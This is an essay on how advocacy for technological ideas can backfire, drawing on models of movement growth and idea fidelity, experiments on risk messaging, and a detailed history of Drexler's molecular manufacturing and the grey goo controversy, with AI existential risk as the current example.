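# How advocacy for important ideas about technology can backfire

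## What it means for advocacy to backfire

Advocacy backfires when it leaves its goal further from being achieved than if nobody had advocated for it. This worry is common with advanced technology, where a few people explain an idea to the public long before anyone can test it in practice, and their first account may determine how everyone else understands it. An early case is molecular manufacturing, Eric Drexler's proposal to build products with atomic precision using nanoscale machinery. Many people know it mainly through "grey goo", a scenario in which machines copy themselves without limit. The current case is AI existential risk.

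AI existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how the subject reached the White House and 10 Downing Street that year, while the editors of *Nature* dismissed such talk as fearmongering. Specialists also disagree widely. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, quote a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some respondents gave far higher numbers than most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) adds that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the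 least concerned. Advocates on this subject are therefore speaking about a risk whose size, and even existence, informed people dispute.

### The comparison with silence

80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* discusses the risk of leaving the world worse than it would have been if you had not acted. Its example is a first-year medical student who comes across an injured pedestrian, announces that they know first aid, and starts treating them. The student appears to be helping, but a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance now doesn't, and the patient may miss out on better care from an experienced doctor. Comparing the patient before and after the first aid would not reveal this harm.

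Whether a campaign did good or harm also depends on how support for the idea would have changed without it, so support can fall after a helpful campaign or rise after a harmful one. If one advocate stays silent, others may still speak. In a 2018 conference talk, Dalton and Vollmer pointed out that whoever first talks about the safe development of AI influences how others talk about it, so someone who speaks before a worse speaker does may do a lot of good.

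A campaign can also be compared with a different one the same advocate could have run. If it works better than silence but worse than a better-worded campaign would have, it has wasted an opportunity but has not backfired. For someone who has already decided to speak, this comparison is probably more useful than the one with silence.

Psychologists often mean something narrower by "backfire". *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* describes the "boomerang or backfire effect" as a listener moving away from the persuader's opinion. Correction backfire, the claim that correcting a false belief strengthens it, is narrower still. A campaign may drive some listeners away from its view and still help overall. It can also do harm even if every listener ends up agreeing, because they may agree with a mistaken version of the idea.

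The potential for harm depends on the field. 80,000 Hours regards global health as fairly safe because it is large and established and its results are often measurable. It thinks AI policy and strategy might be the riskiest area it recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is legitimate, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is coordinating groups with conflicting interests. Dalton and Vollmer say much the same. These judgements come from people in one community, effective altruism, which tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good it can, so they should not count as independent findings.

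### Spreading error and putting people off

Advocacy can backfire by giving listeners a wrong version of the idea or by turning them against it. Dalton and Vollmer call the first "low-fidelity communication" and the second a "reputation hazard". Research on public health campaigns contains a similar distinction. Cho and Salmon's 2007 list of eleven unintended effects, which *A Systematic Scoping Review of Media Campaigns to Develop a Typology* summarises, has separate entries for confusion about a risk and for a reaction opposite to the intended one.

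Either can happen without the other. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* describes a medicine leaflet that showed a pregnant woman under a red circle with a slash. Some readers understood that pregnant women should avoid the product. Others had no objection to the leaflet but wrongly concluded that the product was a contraceptive.

Conversely, an article could be accurate and still put off the readers who most need it. *Effectively Communicating About HIV and Other Health Disparities* reports an experiment in which Black participants read mock news articles about colorectal cancer deaths. Those who read an article framed as a comparison between groups reacted more negatively than those who read about progress or impact, and were less likely to intend to get screened. The difference in intentions between the comparison and progress versions appeared among participants with high medical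 mistrust but not among those with little.

80,000 Hours gives an example of an attractive message from its own early days, when it promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job, such as one in finance, and donating to effective charities. The group thought this was a good option but wasn't confident that it was the best, and it took the opportunity for easy publicity. People liked the story and remembered it, and many still believe that earning to give is the group's top recommendation, even though it has said several times that most people should not do it. Dalton saw the advice simplified to "everyone should go and earn to give", and later to the opposite slogan that no one should. The fidelity model, an account of how well ideas survive retelling, addresses this kind of simplification.

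The remedies also differ. Checking the facts more carefully won't help if a listener finds the message insulting. Removing the parts people dislike may persuade them, but of a different idea from the one worth spreading.

### Awareness and inclination

The usual tool for thinking about the second route is the awareness and inclination model, from *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015). The paper is about when people who have found a good way to help the world should recruit others and when they should do the work itself. The model places each person on two scales. Awareness is how much they know about an idea or movement, and inclination is how favourably they regard it, or would regard it if they knew more. Most people start with little awareness. As they learn more, some become informed supporters and others informed opponents, and both groups then affect how the next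 people to hear of the idea respond to it.

Cotton-Barratt compares two kinds of intervention. Publicity raises awareness across the population, for instance through a stunt that newspapers report widely. Advocacy, as he uses the word, reaches fewer people and mainly improves their inclination toward the movement. Publicity is better if nearly everyone will support the movement once they know enough, or if it has a natural size that nobody can change, because publicity gets it to its final size sooner. Advocacy looks better if the movement is heading for lasting controversy, where everyone knows of it and opinions differ, because early impressions may then change its final size.

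His numerical example shows how large the difference can be. A movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day, and will level off at one million. A controversial opportunity would bring in 300 people at once, a month's growth, but permanently shrink the pool of interested people by 1%. That 1% is only 100 people today, fewer than the 300 gained, but it will be 10,000 at the plateau. Bringing the growth curve forward by a month would add roughly 990,000 people times 30 days, or about 81,000 person-years of work. Having 10,000 fewer people for the twenty years after the plateau would lose 200,000 person-years.

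The Centre for Effective Altruism put the model into practice in *Models of community building* (2019), concluding that it should increase awareness and inclination together, "rather than awareness alone". A footnote adds that inclination seems harder to change than awareness, so the Centre concentrates on raising awareness among people who are already well inclined. This is sensible, but it partly concedes the case for raising awareness first, because Cotton-Barratt lists "inclination is very hard to change" among the conditions for doing so. In the online discussion of *How valuable is movement growth?*, one reader rejected the suggestion that inclination may matter more and said it would not be surprising if inclination proved very hard to change, but nobody in the discussion had data that could settle the question.

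The model also assumes that a movement grows mainly through its own members. This is doubtful for AI risk, since the debate gained prominence after the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, which advocates did not control. Cotton-Barratt notes that where outside events drive growth, recruiting people today may have a much smaller long-term effect, while changing the eventual state of opinion could still be very important. His reasoning implies that publicity about AI risk is less valuable than the basic model suggests, but that a bad impression could do as much harm as the model predicts.

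### A worked example

In this invented example, 400 people favour an idea and 100 oppose it. A campaign then reaches 9,000 more people, of whom 900 come to favour the idea, 1,800 come to oppose it, and 6,300 do not care. We first assume that none of the 9,000 would otherwise have formed a view. In the last column, we assume instead that without the campaign they would have met the idea in hostile press coverage, which would have produced 300 supporters and 2,400 opponents.

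| Invented figures | Before | After the campaign | No campaign, hostile coverage instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 400 | 1,300 | 700 |
| Opposed | 100 | 1,900 | 2,500 |
| Balance | +300 | −600 | −1,800 |

Supporters have more than tripled, from 400 to 1,300, but the number of supporters minus opponents has fallen from 300 to −600. Whether the campaign backfired depends on what the idea needs. If it needs researchers, donors or volunteers, and the opponents will only complain, then the idea is much better off with the additional supporters. This is especially true if the work is urgent, because having people help early then matters more than having a large movement later.

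The balance matters more if the idea needs a law, a treaty or the approval of a sceptical institution, since opponents can block it. Cotton-Barratt thinks that a small favourable group with no opposition may shift policy better than a larger group facing vocal opposition. The balance also matters when people take their opinions from those around them, as the 6,300 indifferent people might. Neither count is quite right, because both treat a mildly irritated reader and a determined legislator as one opponent each.

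Compared with the hostile coverage in the last column, the campaign gained 600 supporters and improved the balance by 1,200. An observer who saw only the first two columns would have called the campaign a disaster for any political purpose.

### What the evidence can show

In real cases, we can't observe what would have happened without the advocacy. There was one public debate about nanotechnology and there is one about AI, and advocates took part in both.

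Case histories fill the gap with judgement. They can establish who said what and in what order, and show that a mechanism is possible. But the people best placed to tell them are often the participants, who know what they intended but also have reasons to prefer one explanation of a failure to another. 80,000 Hours' account of earning to give is an example. It is more believable because it is unflattering to the group, but 80,000 Hours cannot know what reputation it would have had without the early publicity, and says itself that such effects are hard to notice because the alternatives never play out. The group also retells the story of Ignaz Semmelweis, who found in 1847 that doctors could save patients by cleaning their hands, but lost the argument after miscommunications and hospital politics. A clearer explanation might have won his colleagues over, but the history is equally consistent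 with their resisting anyone who made the case.

Experiments supply the missing comparison by random assignment. Critics of AI existential risk have long claimed that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI does now, which would be a backfire for anyone who cares about both. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential risk headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people who read them rated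 those harms as 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, but the third study, with 4,800 participants, found no such effect. All three studies measured the opinions of individuals who had read a few headlines. Editors, funders and legislators may divide their attention differently, which an experiment of this design cannot detect.

Some experiments compare one message with another. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomised trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about various AI harms. Human extinction scored lowest for willingness to act, at 14 out of 100. This result is a reason to open with something else, but it does not by itself mean that mentioning extinction is worse than saying nothing.

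Short experiments also don't show whether an effect lasts. In one study in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The political chat made them feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect had faded when 924 of them returned a week later, though some probably remained. The study measured feelings about a political party after one brief chat, so the rate of decay may not be the same for advocacy about technology. If it is, harm would fade as well as benefit, and a message that annoys people may have no effect a week later unless it is repeated.

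Surveys of an audience before and after an event are cheaper but provide weaker evidence. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin moderated. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, out of about 180 present, the mean estimate of AI extinction risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 respondents with little prior knowledge raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. As Kestin and Soares acknowledge, there was no control group, they were studying their own event, and respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the talk they had just heard. The makeup of the audience is a bigger problem for detecting backfire, because 93% already agreed before the talk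 that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, and anyone repelled by the book's title had probably stayed at home.

A poll of the general public would include those people. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same sentence about extinction. Repeating such polls over the years can show how awareness and inclination change across a country, but not whether the change was caused by advocates, the release of a new chatbot or a month of bad headlines.

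## Nanotechnology from 1986 to 2006: a popular idea and its rejection

Drexler thinks his own warning about grey goo backfired. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that the scenario, which he had introduced to the public, had frightened people, provoked scientists into denying that his proposals could work, and drawn attention away from more serious dangers. Other observers think that his proposals failed for technical reasons, or that researchers rejected him to protect their funding. The order of events matters for deciding between these explanations.

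### From swarms to factories

In 1986 Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book for general readers, and co-founded the Foresight Institute to promote the book's ideas. He extended the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 suggestion that tiny machines might one day build things atom by atom. Drexler proposed machines called assemblers, which would hold reactive molecules in position to bond where a designer wanted them. He used the term "replicator" for an assembler that could build copies of itself.

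Living cells already use molecular machines to build more molecular machines, so Drexler pointed to biology as proof that this is possible. But because only a huge number of microscopic assemblers could build anything large enough to see, the comparison also made people think of swarms of microbes, according to the Foresight Institute's own history of the period.

The book's promises included cures for almost every disease, cheap access to space and manufacturing without pollution. It also had a chapter called "Engines of Destruction". The danger that became famous was that replicators might escape and turn their surroundings into more replicators. If a machine takes a thousand seconds to copy itself and every copy does the same, one machine becomes about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Drexler says he included the danger because he feared that readers would be so taken with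 the benefits that they would ignore the risks. He expected the danger to make them uncomfortable, but not to become the main thing people knew about the subject.

In a 1990 afterword, he wrote that the book had been misleading about the problem of accidents, and that the real problem was abuse. *Nanosystems*, a technical book he published in 1992 and based on his MIT doctoral thesis, replaced the swarm with something like a factory. Computers control the work, conveyors carry molecular parts, and the smallest devices join those parts. Larger devices then assemble the results into products large enough to see and handle. The machine would be about the size of a microwave oven and would run on pure industrial chemicals.

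This change removes most of the reason to fear an accident. A desktop machine that needs a supply of purified chemicals can't spread through a forest. And if factories are also simpler and more efficient, as Drexler argues, nobody has a reason to do the difficult work of designing a replicator that could. But Drexler's factories could still build more factories, so a government that owned one could soon own a great many and use them to make weapons. This is why he came to regard deliberate misuse as the chief danger.

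### How the old picture survived

Far more people heard about swarms of self-replicating machines than about molecular factories. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. He singled out self-replicating assemblers as a threat to humanity and called for a halt to research. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. *Narratives for Nanotech* (Toumey 2005) lists several films from these years with a similarly dark view of the technology, including *The Hulk* and *Agent Cody Banks*. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation in Winnipeg, called for a moratorium on commercial development.

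Like novelists and campaigners, one of Drexler's closest colleagues kept the older version alive. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) reported on a conference that the Foresight Institute held in November 1998, six years after *Nanosystems*. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and a director of the institute, told the magazine that self-replicating assemblers with robotic arms that moved atoms were still the most likely route. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and Merkle may have put it more carefully. But if he was still describing the 1986 picture to journalists, it is hard to blame the public for not knowing that it was out of date.

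### Researchers adopt the word and disown the idea

The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi used the term "nanotechnology" in 1974 to mean very precise machining. Drexler, who has written that he introduced the term, made it famous with a different meaning. Meanwhile, physicists and chemists were learning to work on the same scale by their own methods. In 1990, two researchers at IBM reported that they had moved single atoms and spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Over the next decade, "nanotechnology" came to cover this kind of work too, along with new materials, coatings and electronics that had little to do with assemblers.

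*Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) is a historian's account of how nanotechnology won its funding. In 1992 Drexler testified about molecular manufacturing to a Senate subcommittee under Al Gore, who was enthusiastic. But it was Mihail Roco who turned such interest into a budget. Roco was an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, and he wanted a programme without the exaggerated claims. He organised a review of foreign research in 1997, when the United States was spending about $115 million a year on nanotechnology, and in March 1999 he presented the White House with a plan costing about $500 million. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and Congress approved $465 million for it that autumn. By 2004 federal agencies were spending nearly a billion dollars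 a year.

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was one of the plan's most persuasive supporters. He told a House committee in June 1999 that a "golden new era" was coming, and drew on his own experience of cancer to explain what the research might do for medicine. Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser, spoke in 1998 of manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces to Drexler's writings. Roco later predicted a "golden age". McCray concludes that mainstream scientists took the most extreme visions of the future from people like Drexler and repackaged them.

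Researchers did not take over Drexler's idea of the assembler. Toumey notes that the initiative distanced itself from Drexler's programme in its documents, which protected it from the charge of spending taxpayers' money on fantasies. Researchers also wanted this distance because it let them keep a word that Congress liked, and the hopes that came with it, without having to deliver the machines Drexler had described or take blame for the goo. The Foresight Institute gives much the same explanation, saying that scientists did not want people to expect miracle machines from them, or to blame them for dangers they thought impossible.

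Calling assemblers impossible was also more useful than calling them premature. If they were only decades away, a senator could reasonably ask what the programme was doing to prepare for them, a question that made no sense if they could never exist. Politicians had a recent example of public alarm in mind. At a hearing in May 2000, Senator Christopher Bond spoke of the "hysteria and fear" surrounding genetically modified food.

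This does not mean that Smalley or anyone else was insincere, since people can have good grounds for a conclusion that benefits them. The frightening image of grey goo also did not visibly damage nanotechnology's funding. McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's essay influenced the congressional debate in the summer of 2000, and funding kept growing afterwards. If the image did harm, it was to molecular manufacturing and the discussion of its risks, while nanotechnology in the broad sense was largely unaffected.

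### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

Smalley made his case to the public in September 2001, in *Scientific American*'s *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. According to its subtitle, we would "never" see Drexler's robots. Smalley argued that because a chemical bond depends on all the atoms around it as well as the two it joins, a machine must control every nearby atom to put one in place reliably, and so it needs a separate arm for each. But the arms are themselves made of atoms, and they won't all fit in the space where the reaction happens, which is only about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. He called this the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem: an atom will tend to bond to the arm carrying it, and often the arm won't be able to release it at the right spot. He concluded that neither problem could be avoided.

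Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three further letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the exchange. Drexler objected that Smalley had refuted a machine nobody was proposing. He said his own assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-building machines) do, and would not need a finger for every atom.

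Smalley answered that larger building blocks make the problem worse, because each contains several atoms that might go astray. He also argued that an assembler that works like an enzyme needs water, and that chemistry in water can't make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. An assembler that works without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered, and he asked Drexler what that chemistry was.

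In his second letter, Drexler turned from enzymes to the factory. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, as random motion in a liquid does in ordinary chemistry. Atoms inside each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else would have to hold them. The machine would also prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were meant to meet. If a step gave the wrong product, the designer could change the position, the molecules or the target. Drexler referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the supporting calculations.

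Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. As molecules react, many atoms have to move together along a particular path, and an arm that can move in only a few ways can't guide them all. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably, and maintained that anything better would need a tool very much like an enzyme, which brought back the problem of water.

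So Drexler and Smalley disagreed about how many useful reactions a machine can control by position alone. An experiment could begin to answer that, but neither of them had one. Instead they argued about who had the burden of proof. Drexler thought his proposal should stand until someone found an error in it. Smalley thought it deserved no credit until Drexler produced a working method, and he even took the lack of one as a sign that Drexler privately agreed with him.

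Smalley ended the exchange by describing a recent talk to about 700 school students near Houston, who had been asked to write essays beforehand on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Of the 30 best essays, which he read, nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Thirty selected essays by students who were apparently keen on the subject are poor evidence about the public, but the passage does show that Smalley cared about the fear as well as the chemistry. Earlier in the exchange, he had told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 started his own journey in nanotechnology, so the book had helped bring its best-known opponent into the field.

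### Drexler's regrets and the official review

In their 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. The Institute of Physics announced the paper under the headline "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths". Drexler complains that the *Sydney Morning Herald* muddled this correction by reporting him as saying that there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, that non-replicating weapons were a far more serious danger.

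Drexler was often asked what he would do differently. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks, but he would have chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo". He suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which he thought would have attracted less attention. That name would also have been more accurate, because "grey goo" suggests an accident rather than deliberate misuse.

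His other regret was that he hadn't switched sooner to describing desktop factories. He imagined a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, no more able to move about than a printer. This description would probably have helped, but it isn't clear how much sooner he could have adopted it, since according to the Foresight Institute, the analysis showing that swarms were an inefficient way to build things came after 1986. He could have returned to the popular audience with the new picture in the early 1990s, before Joy and Crichton wrote. A plain correction then might have reached people who would never open a technical book, though nobody can say how many would have remembered it. Experiments suggest which kinds of detail tend to survive retelling.

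Drexler had also asked repeatedly for an independent scientific review, and in 2006 he got something close to one. Congress had directed the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review the nanotechnology initiative every three years. The first review, *A Matter of Size*, had to comment on molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without anything placing them. The committee also chose to consider whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision.

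The committee answered cautiously. It described the theoretical work as "visionary engineering analysis" and said that the reliability of such systems was very hard to predict, and that there seemed to be no experiments that could support a prediction. It therefore recommended experiments to test the abstract models. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presented this as encouragement, which is fair but incomplete. The committee had not repeated Smalley's "never", but it had also not accepted Drexler's view that the principles were already well established.

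### Did grey goo cause the rejection?

Drexler's explanation depends on several claims, and some are better supported than others.

Drexler says that swarms of nanobots came to dominate popular perceptions. This seems to be true of people who had heard of his ideas, including scientists. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, spent several days at a workshop with researchers who worked on nanoscale problems, and said that the vast majority of them did not know Drexler's work apart from the "grey goo" mythology. But most of the public knew nothing about nanotechnology. Toumey wrote in 2005 that there had been practically no public awareness of it in the United States, and McCray cites a poll with a similar result. The word "hysteria", which appears above Drexler's article, therefore seems too strong for the country as a whole. Any damage was probably among scientists,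 officials, journalists and campaigners.

He also says that scientists made false denials because they wanted to escape from grey goo. There is good evidence that Smalley had this motive. Baum reports that Smalley believed speculation about dangers threatened public support for the field, and Drexler quotes him as saying that "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the initiative should go forward. But a motive does not make an argument wrong, so we also need to know whether the denials were false.

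Richard Jones, a physicist who had read *Nanosystems* closely, criticized Drexler's proposals but disagreed with Smalley's conclusion. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on his blog Soft Machines, he called it a carefully written book with no obvious errors, and said that its proposals do not obviously break physical laws. His objections were practical. Many vital components were "black boxes", which Drexler had named but not designed. At this scale, surfaces attract each other strongly and heat constantly jostles everything, and Jones thought that Drexler's supporters badly underestimated the trouble this would cause. They also disagreed on how to get from existing technology to the first working machine. Jones thought it highly implausible that a working device might arrive within a decade, and doubted that the benefits would ever justify the effort.

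If Jones is right, Smalley overstated his case when he called assemblers impossible, and Drexler was entitled to complain. But Jones's reasons, which have nothing to do with grey goo, would have been enough for a funding agency to turn the idea down without proof that it was impossible. Moriarty added that in the fifteen years since the IBM experiment nobody had demonstrated any of the chemical steps that *Nanosystems* describes, and that he knew of no group trying to.

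The dates also count against the idea that public fear started the rejection. According to McCray, one critic called the subject "nanoreligion" in *Science* in 1991, nine years before Joy's essay and the initiative. The 1999 report in MIT Technology Review found that few chemists, physicists or materials scientists believed in assemblers. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, told the magazine that enthusiasm had if anything fallen since the beginning, because researchers now knew more about making things at this scale. The report doesn't mention grey goo. It notes Drexler's warnings about weapons, but the complaints it records are about his chemistry, his refusal to revise his original vision, and his company. He and Merkle both had ties to an organisation that froze people after death in the hope of reviving them. Drexler told the 1998 conference that the absence of this practice from national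 health policy was a "national disgrace", and insisted that "there is no controversy" about who was right.

In 2004 he mentioned none of this among his regrets, only a name and an image, both of which he could have changed without giving up anything he believed. An advocate whose idea has failed will naturally find it easier to believe that he described it badly than that experts understood it and were unconvinced. His account may still be true, and it is to his credit that he accepts some of the blame. His critics had interests too. Jones and Moriarty worked in the field that had taken over the word, and the NSF and a Californian nanotechnology institute supported McCray's research.

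The way the disagreement changed is some evidence for Drexler. In 1998 scientists came to his conference even though they doubted his ideas. A Nobel laureate gave the main talk, more than 120 of the roughly 300 registrants came from universities or government laboratories, and the NSF sponsored a session. Smalley, who had attended in 1995 and 1997, said that Drexler's books had had "a tremendous effect on the field". By the end of 2003 he was accusing Drexler of frightening children. The initiative, Joy's essay and *Prey* all came in between, which is what we'd expect if fear and money had hardened scientists' attitudes. But Smalley's scientific objections were older than this. When the *Scientific American* article came out, Hal Finney (2001) posted parts of it to a mailing list and remarked that it contained nothing new for people who knew Smalley's criticisms.

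Drexler's last claim, that the denials held back research, is the hardest to assess. The new money clearly went elsewhere, but in 1998 he joked that he had never been turned down for a federal grant because he hadn't applied for any. Others may have applied or been put off from applying. Showing that the field lost its funding because of grey goo would require identifying projects that would otherwise have gone ahead, and Drexler's article doesn't name any.

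The most plausible account, I would suggest to nobody's complete satisfaction, combines these explanations.

 

Chemists and physicists doubted assemblers early on, for their own reasons. Once there was a large budget to defend and people associated nanotechnology with the frightening story of grey goo, some of these scientists had reason to say publicly that assemblers were impossible, a stronger claim than the technical evidence supported. On this account, grey goo harmed the discussion of risks more than it harmed research. Drexler wanted people to think about what governments might do with very powerful factories, and Smalley answered that "no such monster" would exist.

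Readers who favor one explanation will draw a different lesson. If Drexler is right, a single memorable phrase can undo years of careful work, and advocates should take as much care in naming a danger as in describing it. His phrase spread a mistaken version of the idea and put off the scientists whose help he needed.

If Jones is right, most of the rejection wasn't a backfire, because scientists would have declined to support a proposal without experimental evidence, whatever it was called. Bad publicity instead deprived Drexler of informed criticism. Moriarty thought that he and Jones were among the few physicists who had bothered to read *Nanosystems*, and the detailed objections he was then putting to Phoenix would have been more useful ten years earlier.

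McCray's history suggests that the advocacy succeeded but benefited other people. Drexler and his allies brought nanotechnology to the attention of policymakers, who then paid for more conventional research. A duller name would have removed one reason to disown him, but his promises were also awkward, because no researcher could keep them. He might have lost control of the word "nanotechnology" even if he had never mentioned a danger.

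The public probably would not have stayed calm even if *Engines of Creation* had left out the danger. Toumey compares nanotechnology with the 1970s arguments over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Supporters promised better drugs, more food and new sources of energy. Opponents warned of an "Armageddon virus", and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the research. Toumey thinks supporters helped cause the fear with their promises, because they were telling people that a few experts would control an extraordinary power over life. *Engines of Creation* made promises at least as large about machines that copy themselves, and someone else would probably have asked what would happen if the machines didn't stop.

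## How ideas lose accuracy as they are retold

Most people who heard of Drexler's swarms of nanobots didn't hear of them from Drexler. Any popular idea spreads this way, and everyone who passes it on may leave something out. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, argued that advocates should choose where to speak partly by how much of the idea will be preserved.

### The fidelity model

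Fidelity is how much of an idea's content and qualifications remains when people pass it on. Vaughan compares the loss of fidelity to the telephone game, in which players whisper a message along a line and the last one says it aloud. If they passed written notes instead, the message would change less, though bad handwriting would still cause some mistakes. If they forwarded an email, the last player would have an exact copy.

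Advocates can usually get their words across, but Vaughan thinks some channels have no room for the many connected points an idea may depend on. The case for earning to give, for instance, depends on who would otherwise take the job and on how the job affects someone's later career. One of its proponents explained this in a 15-page philosophy paper, but a newspaper presented the idea to its readers as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

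The model has four criteria for judging a channel: how many ideas it has room for, how much detail each can have, whether people are in a setting where they might change their minds, and whether the speaker can learn what listeners misunderstood and adjust. An angry political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long conversation does well on all four. Books and podcasts allow plenty of detail, but an author may not find out for years what readers took from a book.

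The Centre for Effective Altruism concluded that it should move away from mass media and towards local groups, in-person meetings and detailed research. The drawback is a smaller audience, since the newspaper articles on earning to give probably reached thousands of times as many people as the philosophy paper did. The model doesn't include an estimate of how many well-informed readers are worth one million badly informed ones.

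Vaughan argues that a garbled version makes more people aware of an idea without making them more favorable to it, which may leave it with fewer supporters in the long run. But this depends on people liking the real idea. If they dislike the idea itself, a more accurate account won't win them over, although they will at least understand what they are rejecting.

### Staying silent and simplifying

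In reply, a campaigner who has trained hundreds of activists to use social media accepts nearly all of this but disagrees that organisations should stay off social media, because other people will discuss their ideas there anyway. The campaigner compares the result to meeting someone who has heard about you from a mutual acquaintance and has a slightly wrong picture of you, which you now have to correct.

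The campaigner's reply seems right for an idea people are already arguing about. It is less persuasive for one that hardly anyone has heard of, where the alternative really is silence. The campaigner draws on relevant experience in politics but gives no measurements of how accurately people understood anything.

Some ideas also do little harm when simplified. Vaughan later acknowledged that the model omitted this, and gave the example of effective giving, the advice to donate to the charities that achieve the most. It resembles things people already believe, and earlier attempts to spread it had caused no particular problems. When asked for counterexamples, another participant in the discussion could think of only one, which had probably affected a single person's donations. It came from a conversation between two people, the kind of channel that ranks highest in the model.

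Kaj Sotala (2017), in *An argument for broad and inclusive "mindset-focused EA"*, went further and proposed spreading a simpler version of effective altruism on purpose. People would learn to apply its concepts to whatever cause they already cared about, even one that effective altruists think is a poor choice. Sotala expected this to do more good in the long run by changing the wider culture.

One way to judge how much the missing details matter is to ask what someone would do if they remembered only the short version. Someone who remembers only that some charities achieve more than others will probably donate a little more effectively than before. The details matter more for AI risk, because a person who remembers only that advanced AI could be very dangerous might support safety testing, or might want their own country to build it first.

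### The chances of a caveat

Small losses can add up quickly as a claim is retold. Suppose each person who retells a claim has an 80% chance of keeping its caveat. The chance that the caveat survives five retellings is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the claim has two caveats and people keep or drop each one independently, the chance that both survive is about 11%.

| Chance of keeping the caveat each time | After 2 retellings | After 5 | After 10 |
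|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.65 | 42% | 12% | 1% |

A claim is usually easier to remember than its caveat. If each retelling keeps the claim with probability 0.95 and, independently, keeps the caveat with probability 0.8, then after five retellings about 25% of listeners hear the claim with its caveat, 52% hear it without, and 23% don't hear the claim. The unqualified version is then about twice as common as the original, even though nobody meant to mislead anyone.

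An advocate can improve these odds by making each retelling more reliable or by reducing the number of retellings, for example by giving people something they can forward unchanged. The 11% figure assumes that people keep or drop each caveat independently. If both caveats are in one short phrase that people repeat or drop together, both survive 33% of the time.

### What happens along a chain of people

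Psychologists have run a version of the telephone game in the laboratory. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015), the topic was triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was disputed and which almost none of the participants had heard of. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles that took different views of it, then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers analysed up to ten people in each of the 15 chains.

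They broke the conversations down into 61 pieces of information and tracked each piece along the chains. In a chain they describe as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces. Thirteen reached the second conversation and three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way also added seven new pieces, two of which survived. Losses were heavier in the first two steps. After that, each piece had about a 0.2 chance of disappearing at each retelling. The 0.8 in the invented example is therefore about right for later retellings but too high for the first ones.

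The chains also lost different information. On average, 53% of the content of one chain's first message was missing from another chain's first message, and by the tenth person this had risen to 87%. One chain ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding. An advocate who corrects the most common misunderstanding may therefore leave many others uncorrected.

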